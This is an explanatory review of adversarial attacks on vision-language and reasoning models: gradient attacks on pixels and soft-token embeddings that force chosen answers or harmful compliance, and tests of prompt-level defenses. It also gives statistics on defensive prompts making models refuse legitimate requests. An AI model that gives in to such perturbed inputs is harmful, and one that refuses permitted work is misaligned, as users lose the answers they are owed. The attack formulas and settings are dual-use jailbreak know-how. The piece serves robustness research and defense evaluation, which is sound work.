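# Why prompt and reasoning-level defenses rarely stop attacks on pixels or embeddings

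## How images enter a language model and how attacks on them are measured

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images, so it can answer a question about a photograph in text. People use these models to caption pictures and read screenshots, and some software agents and robots use them to interpret what a screen or camera shows. The models share a weakness that researchers have studied in older image-recognition networks since the early 2010s. Someone who can compute how a model's output depends on its input can alter an image slightly, often too little for anyone to notice, and make the model give a wrong answer or even one chosen in advance. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

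Many proposed defenses use text to tell the model to distrust the image, ask it to reason for longer, or rephrase the question several times and take a vote over the answers. The model still receives the image the attacker changed. Whether these defenses can help depends on how pixels are converted into a form a language model can process, which is easiest to follow in one small, open model.

### From pixels to embeddings

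*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which joined two existing networks, CLIP and Vicuna. CLIP is an image encoder that had learned to match pictures with captions, and Vicuna is a chat model. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced a revised version, LLaVA-1.5, which researchers still use to test attacks. A user might give LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a soccer ball on grass and ask what shape the ball is.

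The software first scales the photograph to 336 × 336 pixels. Each pixel has three color values, so the image is a list of 338,688 numbers between 0 and 255. The encoder has 24 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). It divides the image into a 24 × 24 grid of patches and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers that summarizes its contents. This gives the 576 visual tokens per image that *Script* (2025) reports.

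A small connecting network, the projector, then converts each vector into the format that Vicuna uses for text. A language model never handles letters. For every word piece, or token, in its input it looks up a vector known as an embedding, and the projector's job is to produce vectors of the same kind from the picture. Liu and colleagues write the step as

H = W · Z, with Z = g(X)

where X is the image, g the encoder, Z the encoder's output, W the projector and H the resulting embeddings, each exactly as long as the embedding of a word piece. (LLaVA-1.5 has a two-layer network in place of the single matrix W.) Vicuna receives one sequence that holds the system prompt, the image embeddings and the question. It writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it.

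Nothing in the language model's computation inherently ranks the system prompt above the image. Some models put a marker before and after the image, as *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes, but the image vectors still pass through the same layers as the system prompt. Any tendency to trust the system prompt over the image has to come from training. LLaVA's encoder got no such training. Liu and colleagues kept its weights fixed both while they fitted the projector on 595,000 captioned images and while they tuned the projector and language model on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) points out that multimodal models therefore inherit the adversarial weaknesses of the encoders they reuse.

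LLaVA is old, but its design is still in use. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) presents that design as the minimal template for this kind of assistant, and later InternVL models keep the same chain of encoder, projector and language model. Some systems have a more elaborate connector. In all of these, every step from pixel to answer is differentiable. This matters to an attacker because calculus can be used to work out how a change in any pixel shifts the probability of any answer.

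### Why pixels are easier to optimize than words

An attacker who works through text must pick each token from a fixed vocabulary. A gradient, the list of slopes that shows how a quantity responds to each input number, may point toward a more effective embedding, but usually no token has that embedding. Pixel values have almost no such gaps. They come in 256 levels, but an attacker can treat them as continuous and round at the end, as Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) did in *Image Hijacks*.

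*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares the number of possible image and text inputs. In MiniGPT-4, another open model, a 224 × 224 image fills 32 token positions and can take about 10^362,507 forms, while 32 words from a 10,000-word dictionary allow 10^128. These counts explain little by themselves, since nobody searches either space exhaustively. A more informative experiment pursued the same objective through the image and through text of equal length. The text search took roughly 12 times the computation and still ended further from the goal, even though the text could be any gibberish and the image had to stay close to a photograph of a panda.

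A failed text attack also doesn't show that a model is safe, because the attack may have missed a prompt that works. Carlini and colleagues used brute force to build test cases for GPT-2 that each had a known working prompt. The better of the two text attacks they tried found a working prompt in 11% of cases, and in 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Standard gradient descent on images succeeded in every attempt on every open vision-language model they tested. Qi and colleagues caution that no theorem guarantees this gap and that better search over text could narrow it. A later text attack succeeded 82% of the time in one of Bailey and colleagues' tests, but only 13.5% of the time in another, where the model had to produce one exact sentence.

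An attacker who controls the model's internals can skip the image and insert vectors directly into the sequence. These vectors, called soft tokens, are embeddings that need not match any real word or image. Soft tokens give an attacker more freedom than pixels do, because a picture can only produce embeddings that the encoder and projector can output. A successful soft-token attack proves that the language model misbehaves on some sequence of vectors, but does not show whether any picture could produce that sequence. Bailey and colleagues encountered this limit in informal trials, where they could not bring an image's embeddings close enough to those of a written sentence to change the model's behavior much. The attack worked when they optimized the image for its effect on the answer, regardless of what its embeddings resembled.

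### Budgets and projected gradient descent

An attacker adds a change δ, called the adversarial perturbation, to a clean image x, and the model receives x + δ. The perturbation budget ε caps the size of δ. Usually, no color value may change by more than ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. With ε = 8/255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and all 338,688 values may change at once. Bailey and colleagues also tested a rule that lets the attacker repaint a small square completely but not change the rest of the image. A square covering 7% of the image forced the model to output a chosen sentence 95% of the time.

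The budget ε is a proxy for how invisible a change to an image is, and only some attackers need the change to be invisible. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious user, who wants a chatbot to break its own rules and has no need to hide the change, from a malicious third party, who plants an image for an honest user's assistant to open. A defense that holds only at small ε has some value against the third party but very little against the malicious user.

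The standard way to find δ is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out for image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, and L is the loss, which the attacker wants to raise, such as how improbable the correct answer is under the model. The gradient ∇ₓL has one slope for each color value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every value with a nonzero slope moves by the full step size α. The projection Π returns any value that has left the budget to its edge, and implementations also keep values inside the legal range. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a value that starts at 120 and always has a positive slope goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and stays there. *Capability and Robustness Cannot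 Both Be Free* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, uses the same step-to-budget ratio for 10 steps. Qi and colleagues ran 5,000 steps. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε.

To get a chosen output, the attacker turns the plus sign into a minus and lowers a different loss:

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, text, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The yᵢ are the tokens of the target answer, and "text" stands for all the words the model receives, including any defensive instruction. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA by adjusting its weights to minimize this same quantity on fixed images, whereas the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

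*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports results for this attack on the soccer ball, with "Cube" as the target. It also extends the attack to the color, texture and shape of objects in four pictures, at ε = 16/255. Undefended LLaVA-1.5 answered with the attacker's word after about six steps on average.

To test how reliably PGD finds adversarial images, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attacker relying only on gradients would do much better. That evidence comes from small classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs. It also assumes that the gradients help the attacker find adversarial images, and a defense can degrade the gradients without removing any of those images.

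### The demonstrations of 2023

In 2023 several groups showed that the method carries over from classifiers to safety-trained chat models. Qi and colleagues optimized one image on 66 derogatory sentences, and it made MiniGPT-4 comply with many harmful requests that those sentences did not cover. Bailey and colleagues optimized an image to make LLaVA reply with one fixed sentence whatever the user asked. It worked on 99% of unseen user requests at a budget of ε = 8/255, on 94% at 4/255 and on none at 2/255. Such a sharp drop is a good reason to always report an attack's success rate with its budget. The models were small by present standards.

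### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

The easiest goal for an attacker is to make the model give any wrong answer, which the attacker does by raising the loss on the correct one. Making the model produce particular words is harder. Jailbreaks, which elicit material the model was trained to refuse, mostly belong in this second category, although the attacker may accept a wide range of replies.

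The third goal is to make the model obey an instruction in an untrusted image. The image must work with questions the attacker has never seen, so Bailey and colleagues summed the loss over tens of thousands of user requests. In one case they tried to make LLaVA act as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, including when the user asked which river runs beside it. This succeeded on 5% of test questions at ε = 8/255, whereas the attack that made the model output a fixed sentence had reached 99% at the same ε. Success reached 70% at ε = 64/255. An attacker can also print an instruction in the picture, which requires no gradients, or combine printed text with optimized pixels, as McDonald and colleagues did in another experiment. A defense against printed words does not necessarily stop optimized pixels.

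Attackers also differ in what they can see of the model:

- With the weights, the attacker can compute exact gradients and run PGD directly. This is a white-box attack.
- With scores, meaning the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, the attacker can try a change, see whether the score improves and keep it if so. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* uses such a method, the Square Attack, to check its PGD results. The Square Attack pushed the robot's actions further from normal than PGD had, so a short PGD run is no upper limit on the damage.
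- With outputs only, the attacker sees finished answers. One option is to query many times. Another is a transfer attack, in which the attacker optimizes the image on an open model, the surrogate, and tries it on the hidden one.

Surveys define levels of attacker access slightly differently. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, include a middle "gray-box" level for attackers who know the architecture but not the weights. Jain and colleagues also count knowledge of the encoder alone as gray-box, a realistic case because many models share an encoder. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video. Black-box access, which includes attackers who see scores and those who see only outputs, is assumed in 36, and white-box access in 16.

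How much access an attacker needs to the target model depends on the attack's goal. Bailey and colleagues trained images on LLaVA to make it output a fixed sentence, but the images worked in 0% of attempts on BLIP-2, a different open model. Training on two models at once did not help with a third. Images meant only to cause a wrong answer transfer between models much better.

### Where a defense can act

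Defenses differ in which stage of the pathway they touch.

| Stage | What the defender changes | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The image, before the encoder processes it | Random noise, JPEG compression, cleaning with an image generator |
| Encoder | The encoder's weights | Training on attacked images |
| Prompt | The text around the image | An instruction to disregard suspicious content |
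| Reasoning | How much the model writes, or how many answers it samples | Step-by-step reasoning, self-checking, voting |
| Output check | What happens to the finished answer | A filter or a second model that can block it |

McDonald and colleagues use the term security specification for an instruction that tells the model to resist the attacker's part of the input. It is the typical prompt-level defense, and reasoning-level defenses often rely on one too, stated or implied, because the model needs a rule to apply in its extra reasoning. Neither kind of defense changes the encoder. If the encoder has turned a ball into vectors that the language model treats as a cube, a longer prompt does not correct those vectors. An output check that sees only the answer has even less information, because nothing about the word "cube" shows that it is wrong. A robust encoder, which is trained so that small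 pixel changes have little effect on its output, intervenes before the vectors reach the language model.

Pixel-level defenses act before any others and can look effective. Qi and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and then uses an image generator to remove it. An attacked image at ε = 16/255 had raised the share of toxic replies from MiniGPT-4 from 34.8% to 53.6%, and DiffPure at a middle noise setting lowered it to 37.5%. Bailey and colleagues got more mixed results with random noise and JPEG compression, since images from attacks that used larger pixel changes or movable patches held up better. Both groups optimized their attack images with no defense in place, and both warn that an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defense, might do better.

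### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still answers correctly under attack. The two need not add up to 100%, because the model can give a wrong answer that is not the attacker's target, such as "flat" when the target is "cube".

Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without clean accuracy. McDonald and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model than LLaVA-1.5, on 200 photographs that other researchers had attacked through surrogates at ε = 16/255. Choosing among 1,000 labels without step-by-step reasoning, it classified 57% of the clean versions correctly and 13% of the attacked ones. Its error rate was therefore 87% under attack, but it was already 43% on the clean versions. The attack caused errors on at least 77% of the images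 the model had first classified correctly. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell less on the same photographs, from 69.5% to 38%, but it had only 30 labels to choose from.

Success rates depend just as much on how success is judged. Bailey and colleagues required an exact match with the target sentence. Most replies to their text attack contained that sentence followed by a few stray tokens and were counted as failures, so the 13.5% success rate for text partly reflects the strict rule. Carlini and colleagues used a looser test. They searched the reply for a forbidden word, which counts the attack as a success even when the model adds that it was only joking, though they found fewer than ten such cases.

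Some experiments report the attacker's remaining loss, or the number of PGD steps before the attack succeeds. When every model is eventually broken, these measures show which was harder to break. But an attack that needs 60 steps instead of 25 still succeeds, and the extra steps may take only seconds or minutes on a single graphics card.

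## How gradient attacks account for the defense text

An attacker who knows a model's defensive prompt needs no special technique to get around it. The loss for a chosen output already depends on all the text the model receives. With that text split into the defense text d and the user's question q, the attacker's problem is:

minimize over δ: L(δ) = −log p(y | x + δ, d, q), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

In the soccer-ball test by McDonald and colleagues, the question q is what shape the ball is, the defense text d is an instruction to trust a written description of a round ball if the image conflicts with it, and the target answer y is "Cube".

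The attacker cannot change d, and d stays the same from one step to the next, so it is a constant in this loss. It does not drop out of the gradient, as an added number would. It stays inside p, and the attacker computes every gradient with the defense text in place. By the chain rule, that gradient has two factors:

∇L = Jᵀ · ∂L/∂H

The matrix J describes how each pixel value moves the image embeddings H. LLaVA's encoder processes the image separately from the text, so the defensive prompt d has no effect on J. The other factor, ∂L/∂H, describes how each embedding affects the probability of "Cube". It depends on d because the language model combines the text with the image embeddings. If the prompt makes the model rely less on the ball's outline and more on its seams, ∂L/∂H shrinks for the outline and grows for the seams. The next PGD step then changes the pixels accordingly, even if the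 attacker doesn't understand why the prompt works.

Including the defense prompt in the optimization adds little computation, since a short prompt adds a few dozen tokens to a sequence that already holds 576 image tokens. An image optimized without the prompt may well fail once the prompt is present, but the attacker can rerun the optimization with it included. An attacker who knows the prompt only roughly can sum the loss over several guesses, much as Bailey and colleagues summed it over user requests.

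Carlini and colleagues describe the general case as an attacker's input placed between two fixed parts of a prompt. But the prompts around their successful image attacks were ordinary conversation and did not warn the model about manipulated images.

### A linear example

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the output. They started with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

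Let s be the logit of "cube" minus the logit of "round". A logit is the raw score a model gives a candidate answer before it converts scores into probabilities, and "cube" is eˢ times as likely as "round". The model answers "cube" once s rises above zero. In a linear model,

s(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ + b

The attacker maximizes w·δ by moving every pixel value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so δ = ε · sign(w). This makes w·δ equal to ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average absolute weight.

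For a LLaVA-1.5 image, n is 338,688. Take m to be 0.001 logits per unit of pixel value, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. (This m is an assumption for the sake of the example, not a measurement.) A budget of 8/255 then gives

(8/255) × 0.001 × 338,688 ≈ 10.6 logits

The average pixel value contributes only 0.00003 logits. Together they multiply the odds of "cube" over "round" by about 40,000.

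A defensive prompt that lowers s by 3 logits would make "cube" 20 times less likely relative to "round". To cancel the prompt, the attacker needs ε = 3/338.688 ≈ 0.0089, or about 2.3/255, which is two or three brightness levels per value. If the model already preferred "round" by 4 logits before the prompt was added, the attacker has 7 logits to overcome, and ε = 5.3/255 is enough.

The defense prompt changes the outcome only when the model's margin without it is close to what the perturbation budget can overcome. With a margin of 8 logits, the prompt raises the total to 11, so an attack that would have worked at a budget of 8/255 fails, though it works again at 9/255.

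Random noise of the same size achieves almost nothing. If every value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and with equal weights the typical total is ε·m·√n, or about 0.02 logits. The optimized change has about 580 times the effect. A model that handles grainy photographs well may therefore still be easy to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same gap in networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. After ordinary training, the error rate on attacked digits was 89.4%. Adding random noise to the training images reduced it only to 86.2%, while training on attacked digits reduced it to 17.9%.

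The calculation is exact for a truly linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed every pixel by 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, a large change that still leaves the digits legible.

### What the linear example leaves out

The example treats the defense text as a fixed handicap. In a real model, the text can also change how strongly the answer depends on the image, so a better description is

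s(x, d) = w(d)·x + b(d)

A prompt that shrinks w(d) can help more than one that only lowers b(d), because it weakens the effect of every pixel change. An instruction to ignore the whole image should shrink w(d), but a model that fully obeyed it could no longer answer questions about the image. Defensive prompts usually ask for something more selective, such as ignoring whatever looks manipulated. The model then has to identify the manipulation from the same embeddings that the attacker controls.

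The effect of a defensive prompt also varies between models. McDonald and colleagues found that one added about one step to the attack on plain LLaVA-1.5 but doubled the number of steps on a version trained heavily on attacked images. That difference is hard to explain if the prompt simply made every model harder to attack by the same amount.

Another simplification is that w stays the same as the image changes. Neural networks are close to linear only over short distances, so the true gain may be smaller or larger than ε·m·n. This is also why PGD recomputes the gradient at every step. Pixel values already at 0 or 255 can move in only one direction. Goodfellow and colleagues note that deep networks, unlike linear models, can represent functions that stay nearly constant around each training image, but ordinary training does not require them to learn such functions. The example therefore explains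 why attacks on ordinary networks are easy, but it does not prove that every network must be vulnerable.

Doubling an image's width and height would quadruple the attacker's gain only if the average weight stayed the same. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that in many standard architectures, before training, the total m·n grows only with the square root of the number of input values. Doubling the width and height would then raise the gain from 10.6 logits to about 21, rather than the 42 that a constant average weight would give.

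Finally, the example has a one-word target. A longer target adds a loss term for every token, each with its own weights. Goodfellow and colleagues note that in classifiers with many labels, usually no single perturbation aligns with all the weight vectors. The same conflict arises when one image has to produce different answers to different questions. This may partly explain why Bailey and colleagues found it so much easier to force one fixed sentence than to make LLaVA answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome.

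### Why text is harder to optimize

An attacker who changes text minimizes the same loss but has to switch between discrete tokens, and a gradient predicts the effect of a switch poorly. Gradient attacks on text estimate a good direction among the embeddings and then convert the result back to valid tokens. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call the current versions "still unreliable" because a small change in wording can shift the output unpredictably. They generally recommend attacks that search over text directly.

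Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used compromise, uses gradients only to list promising token swaps, then runs the model on the candidates to see which ones lower the loss. Nasr and colleagues note that optimizing a suffix of just 20 tokens takes 500 steps with 512 model queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. A PGD step on an image needs one forward and one backward pass and updates all 338,688 values at once.

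Fixed text does hinder attacks on words. Carlini and colleagues tested ARCA, a text attack that could set 30 tokens either before or after the user's question. On the language model LLaMA, it succeeded 61% of the time when its tokens came after the question, close to the start of the reply, and 2% of the time when they came before the question. On Vicuna, which had been through safety training, the figures were only 8% and 6%.

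Vicuna looks fairly robust by that test, but the image attacks succeeded every time against LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which use Vicuna as their language model. Carlini and colleagues conjecture that better text attacks could succeed too. A defensive prompt that usually withstands gradient attacks on text may likewise do so because the optimizer is weak, and attackers can optimize pixels much more effectively. Nasr and colleagues also beat several prompt-level defenses with other kinds of search, so weak gradients offer little protection even against text attacks.

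### Attacks on embeddings

Soft tokens show what happens to a text model when the attacker can take small steps. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, added between 1 and 20 freely chosen vectors to a request and updated them all at once:

e ← e − α · sign(∇L(e))

This attack is PGD without the projection step, because the perturbation has no size limit. The loss L is low when the model is likely to begin its reply with a compliant phrase.

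They attacked four open models with a standard set of harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 100% of requests in every setting but one, where it reached 99.4%, when vectors were optimized separately for each request. Replies began compliantly after nine steps on average, which they estimate is four orders of magnitude faster than comparable attacks on tokens. Their count favors the attacker, because they generated replies repeatedly during the optimization and counted a request as broken if any reply contained none of the refusal phrases they searched for. In one case the rate fell from 100% to 68.5% when they counted only the first reply that began as intended.

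A single set of vectors could also work on requests it wasn't optimized for. Schwinn and colleagues optimized one set on 130 requests and tested it on the rest. After 90 steps, it succeeded 93.6% of the time on those remaining requests.

### Soft tokens against reasoning models

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested soft tokens against a defensive instruction on o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They told the model to ignore everything between two tags, then gave it a math problem. The attacker controlled only what was between the tags and tried to make the model give one of three wrong answers: 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven.

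Reasoning complicates the attacker's loss. The defense text is the same every time, but the model writes new reasoning on every run, and the attacker can't compute a gradient through the random choice of words. Zaremba and colleagues handled this by collecting samples first. They had the model solve a set of training problems at several levels of reasoning effort and kept what it wrote. Then they optimized the soft tokens to make those same samples of reasoning, followed by the wrong answer, as likely as possible:

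L(e) = −Σᵢ log p(cᵢ, ỹᵢ | d, e, qᵢ)

Here e denotes the soft tokens, cᵢ the sampled reasoning for problem qᵢ, and ỹᵢ the wrong answer. The attack was then tested on new problems, with the model generating fresh reasoning for each. The loss does not guarantee success on these problems, because the new reasoning may follow steps that the samples did not cover.

The unconstrained attack still worked, and its success rate quickly approached 100% as the attacker used more soft tokens. During optimization, the vectors grew to norms (lengths) more than 1,000 times those of ordinary token embeddings.

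Zaremba and colleagues therefore tried a capped version, in which they shrank the vectors back to the average norm of a real token every few steps. Their most detailed results are for multiplication problems where the attacker's target was the correct answer plus one. More reasoning lowered the attacker's success, but with enough soft tokens the attack remained quite effective at every level of reasoning they tested. The attack did not work by cutting the reasoning short, and in some cases the model reasoned for longer than usual. Across all the soft-token experiments, extra reasoning helped on nearly all tasks, but it helped least when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

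The capped results probably understate what an attacker could do. Zaremba and colleagues say the cap makes optimization harder, so they are less confident that no stronger attack exists. The cap is also loose, because it restricts a vector's length but not its distance from real tokens. When they used a single capped soft token, it still ended up far from the embedding of any real token.

In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one vector to make words such as "Wait" and "But" likely after each step of reasoning, so that the model would keep reconsidering and never finish. Four open reasoning models then ran to the 4,000-token limit on every problem in three sets of math questions. Before the attack, one of them, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, had averaged 921 tokens on one of the sets and hit the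 limit on 2% of the problems.

Zhang and colleagues then tried two prompts that ask for brief reasoning and a method that skips the reasoning section. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time on all four models. They had trained the vector on plain problems and answers, without tuning it to these measures. However, the measures were meant to save computation, not to withstand an attacker.

### When an embedding attack seems to fail

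A low success rate for an unconstrained attack is a reason to suspect that the attack was too weak. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced a defense that trains the model's weights so that its internal activity is disrupted when it starts to produce harmful text. In the original evaluation, embedding attacks succeeded only 15.7% of the time on a Mistral model and 9.6% on a Llama 3 model.

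Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found these figures implausible, because unconstrained attacks on continuous inputs had reached 100% in other domains. They reran the test with three changes to the attack:

| Embedding attack | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 15.7% | 9.6% |
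| Sign-based steps and a meaningful starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

The original optimizer was very sensitive to its step size, and it started from a row of "x" tokens, which made the model's replies trail off into more "x" tokens. Fixing both problems required no extra computation. The last change was to generate a reply every five steps and count the attack as successful if any of the 20 replies was harmful. This standard is more lenient than judging one final reply, but it is fair for an attacker who can run the model and keep the best result.

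Schwinn and Geisler did not tune any settings. The same attack also reached a 100% success rate on three models without circuit breakers, so the weakness is not specific to this defense. Schwinn and Geisler recommend unconstrained embedding attacks as a sanity check. If an attacker who can change the input without limit fails most of the time, the optimization most likely went wrong.

### Attackers who cannot set embeddings

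One objection to all these experiments is that users of a commercial model can't supply embeddings directly. They send words and files, which the provider's software turns into embeddings. Zaremba and colleagues themselves call soft tokens unrealistic for this reason, and Schwinn and Geisler say much the same about tests of proprietary models.

Zhang and colleagues ran into this barrier when they replaced their trained vector with the closest real token and the attack stopped working. They added noise during training so that the vector would tolerate larger errors. Training succeeded even with noise about ten times the typical spread of the model's embedding values, but the closest token still had no effect. Moving the vector to a real token every 300 steps also failed. In the end, they wrote the vector into the model's weights as the embedding of a rare token, which works only if the victim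 downloads the altered model. These failures show that looking up the nearest token is a poor way to find a text with the same effect, though such a text may still exist.

Anyone running a model with open weights can set its embeddings, but they can also delete the defensive prompt, so they don't need soft tokens to overcome it. Safety training is harder to remove because it is in the weights, and embedding attacks are a practical threat to it. Schwinn and colleagues compared these attacks with fine-tuning Llama 2 to undo its safety training. Fine-tuning reached a success rate of 88.8% after 50 steps, while the embedding attack matched it after 30 steps and used a quarter of the memory.

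Embedding attacks can also reveal information that training was meant to remove from a model. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. It answered 3.6% of their questions correctly, down from 34.5% for the original model. Under the best embedding attack, it answered up to 30.9% correctly, even though the attack only optimized for a cooperative opening and never included the answer. Sampling 100 answers per question without optimized vectors recovered 27.8%, so some of the recovery comes from repeated attempts.

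The objection is weaker for vision-language models, because many services accept images, which give outside attackers limited influence over the embeddings. In the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, the attacker has only 338,688 pixel values to control 576 image embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, or about 2.4 million numbers in total. But the attacker needs only one combination of embeddings that works, and Zhang and colleagues succeeded with a single vector.

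Zaremba and colleagues suggest that soft tokens might give an upper bound on an attacker's success. This holds for unconstrained soft tokens if the optimizer finds a near-optimal attack, because they can reproduce any embeddings that an image produces in the same positions. But the bound is of little practical use, since the success rate is close to 100%. Capping the soft tokens' norm gives more informative numbers but no bound for images, whose embeddings need not have the norm of an average word. Zaremba and colleagues list gradient attacks on multimodal inputs, which they consider more realistic than unrestricted soft tokens, as future work.

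## Defenses that add instructions to the prompt

A defensive prompt is text that the defender adds to a user's request to make the model more cautious. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it can also be used on a model that the defender can reach only through a web service. The simplest kind is a fixed warning. In *AdaShield*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested one against FigStep, an attack that prints a forbidden request in a picture above an empty numbered list and asks the model to fill in the items. The warning, written by FigStep's inventors, tells the model to check the image for text and to refuse if that text is harmful. On LLaVA-1.5, it lowered FigStep's success rate only from 70.5% to 64.9%.

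Wang and colleagues then wrote a longer fixed prompt telling the model to inspect the image for suspicious text or objects, consider the image and request together, answer "I am sorry" if they are dangerous, and otherwise do as the user asks. FigStep's success rate fell to 26%, but rose back to 62% when they replaced "I am sorry" with a general order not to engage. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, which counted an attack as successful unless the reply contained a stock refusal phrase. But the full prompt also reduced the success rate from 87.2% to 35.6% when a GPT model judged whether the reply addressed the harmful request.

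### Prompts written for each input

A fixed prompt gives the same guidance for a medical question as for a political one. AdaShield's adaptive version builds a pool of more specific prompts in advance. A second language model receives a harmful request that got past the defense, along with the target model's reply, and rewrites the prompt until the target model refuses. Prompts that also work on a few other requests go into the pool, each stored with its original request. For a new request, the software uses CLIP to convert the text and image into vectors, finds the most similar stored request and adds its prompt. If no stored request is similar enough, the software adds no prompt, to avoid needlessly refusing ordinary requests. On LLaVA-1.5, FigStep's success rate fell to 10.5%. The success rate for MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests conveyed largely through images, fell from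 75.8% to 15.2%.

The images used in both attacks were not designed to defeat AdaShield. Wang and colleagues designed the prompts for harmful content that a person could read or recognize in the picture. They left optimized pixels to future work, partly because they considered image cleaning and training on attacked images effective against those. The lookup depends on CLIP's image vector, which pixel changes can move, so an informed attacker might be able to push a request below the similarity threshold, where the model gets no defensive prompt. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

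*RapGuard* (Jiang, Tan and Yue, 2024) has the model answer each request normally and then check its own answer for harm. If the answer passes, the user receives it. Otherwise, the model writes a rationale, a short analysis of what could be risky about the image and request together. The software turns the rationale into a defensive prompt, and the model answers again with that prompt. The method is meant to catch harmful combinations of an image and a request that look harmless separately, such as a picture of alcoholic drinks and a request to teach a child to buy one. An ordinary request takes two passes through the model, and a flagged one takes four.

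On MM-SafetyBench images with printed keywords, RapGuard raised the share of harmless replies from 51.4% to 98.0%, compared with 89.1% for AdaShield. These averages cover nine of the benchmark's 13 scenarios, because Jiang and colleagues left out those that even text-only models handle poorly. In their other safety test, the harmful intent is explicit in the user's text. Neither test included an attacker who optimized pixels or knew about RapGuard. All four of RapGuard's passes use the same image, so a perturbation that corrupts the first answer could also corrupt the check and the rationale.

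### Prompts combined with image cleaning

In *CoDefend*, Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025) address optimized pixels by changing the image as well as the text. They trained an image generator on pairs of attacked and clean pictures to remove the perturbation. A separate language model then adds a short prefix to the user's question. They produced its training examples by using gradients to search for words that helped two open vision-language models answer correctly about cleaned images.

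CoDefend's tests used images from four existing attacks, none of them optimized against the cleaner or the prefix. When an attack aimed for a particular output, cleaning alone cut its success rate to 0%, so the prefix could not lower it further. DiffPure, the older cleaning method, also reached 0%.

Question-answering accuracy is a better measure of what the prefix adds. When the training data included the same kinds of attack as the test, adding the prefix to cleaning raised accuracy in five of seven tests. In one test of BLIP, an older open model, accuracy rose from 60.9% to 65.2%. But the reported percentages are consistent with test sets of only 18 to 32 images, which would make four of the five gains a single image each. When the training data covered just one attack, the prefix lowered accuracy in three of the five tests on unfamiliar attacks and raised it in one. In the worst case,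 BLIP scored 61.8% with no defense, 64.1% with cleaning and 56.5% with cleaning plus the prefix. Nearly all of CoDefend's benefit therefore seems to come from the cleaner.

### The case for defensive prompts

Defensive prompts add very little response time. *Tit-for-Tat* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5 took 1.85 seconds on a benign request with AdaShield and 1.81 seconds without it. Harmful requests took 2.4 seconds with AdaShield instead of 9.5, presumably because a refusal is short.

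They also block many known attacks. *MMJ-Bench* (2024) tested AdaShield on six models with MM-SafetyBench. The average attack success rate fell from about 22% to 3.5% with the fixed prompt and to 2% with the adaptive version. This is useful because anyone can print words in a picture, and many attackers will reuse attacks that have worked before.

The main drawback of these defenses is that the model refuses more legitimate requests. Hao and colleagues found that with AdaShield, the share of benign requests answered acceptably in their MM-SafetyBench test fell from 95.6% to 66.1% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 97.1% to 36.7% on Qwen-VL-Chat. Wang and colleagues had seen little harm from the adaptive version on a general test of visual abilities, where LLaVA-1.5's score went from 36.8 to 36.3, but their fixed prompt lowered MiniGPT-v2's score on the same test from 14.8 to 1.4.

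Results also depend heavily on the wording. Hao and colleagues tried their own short instructions, such as "Safety takes the highest priority". On LLaVA-1.5, these lowered the attack success rate from 78.3% to 67.3%, while AdaShield lowered it to 12.8% on the same benchmark.

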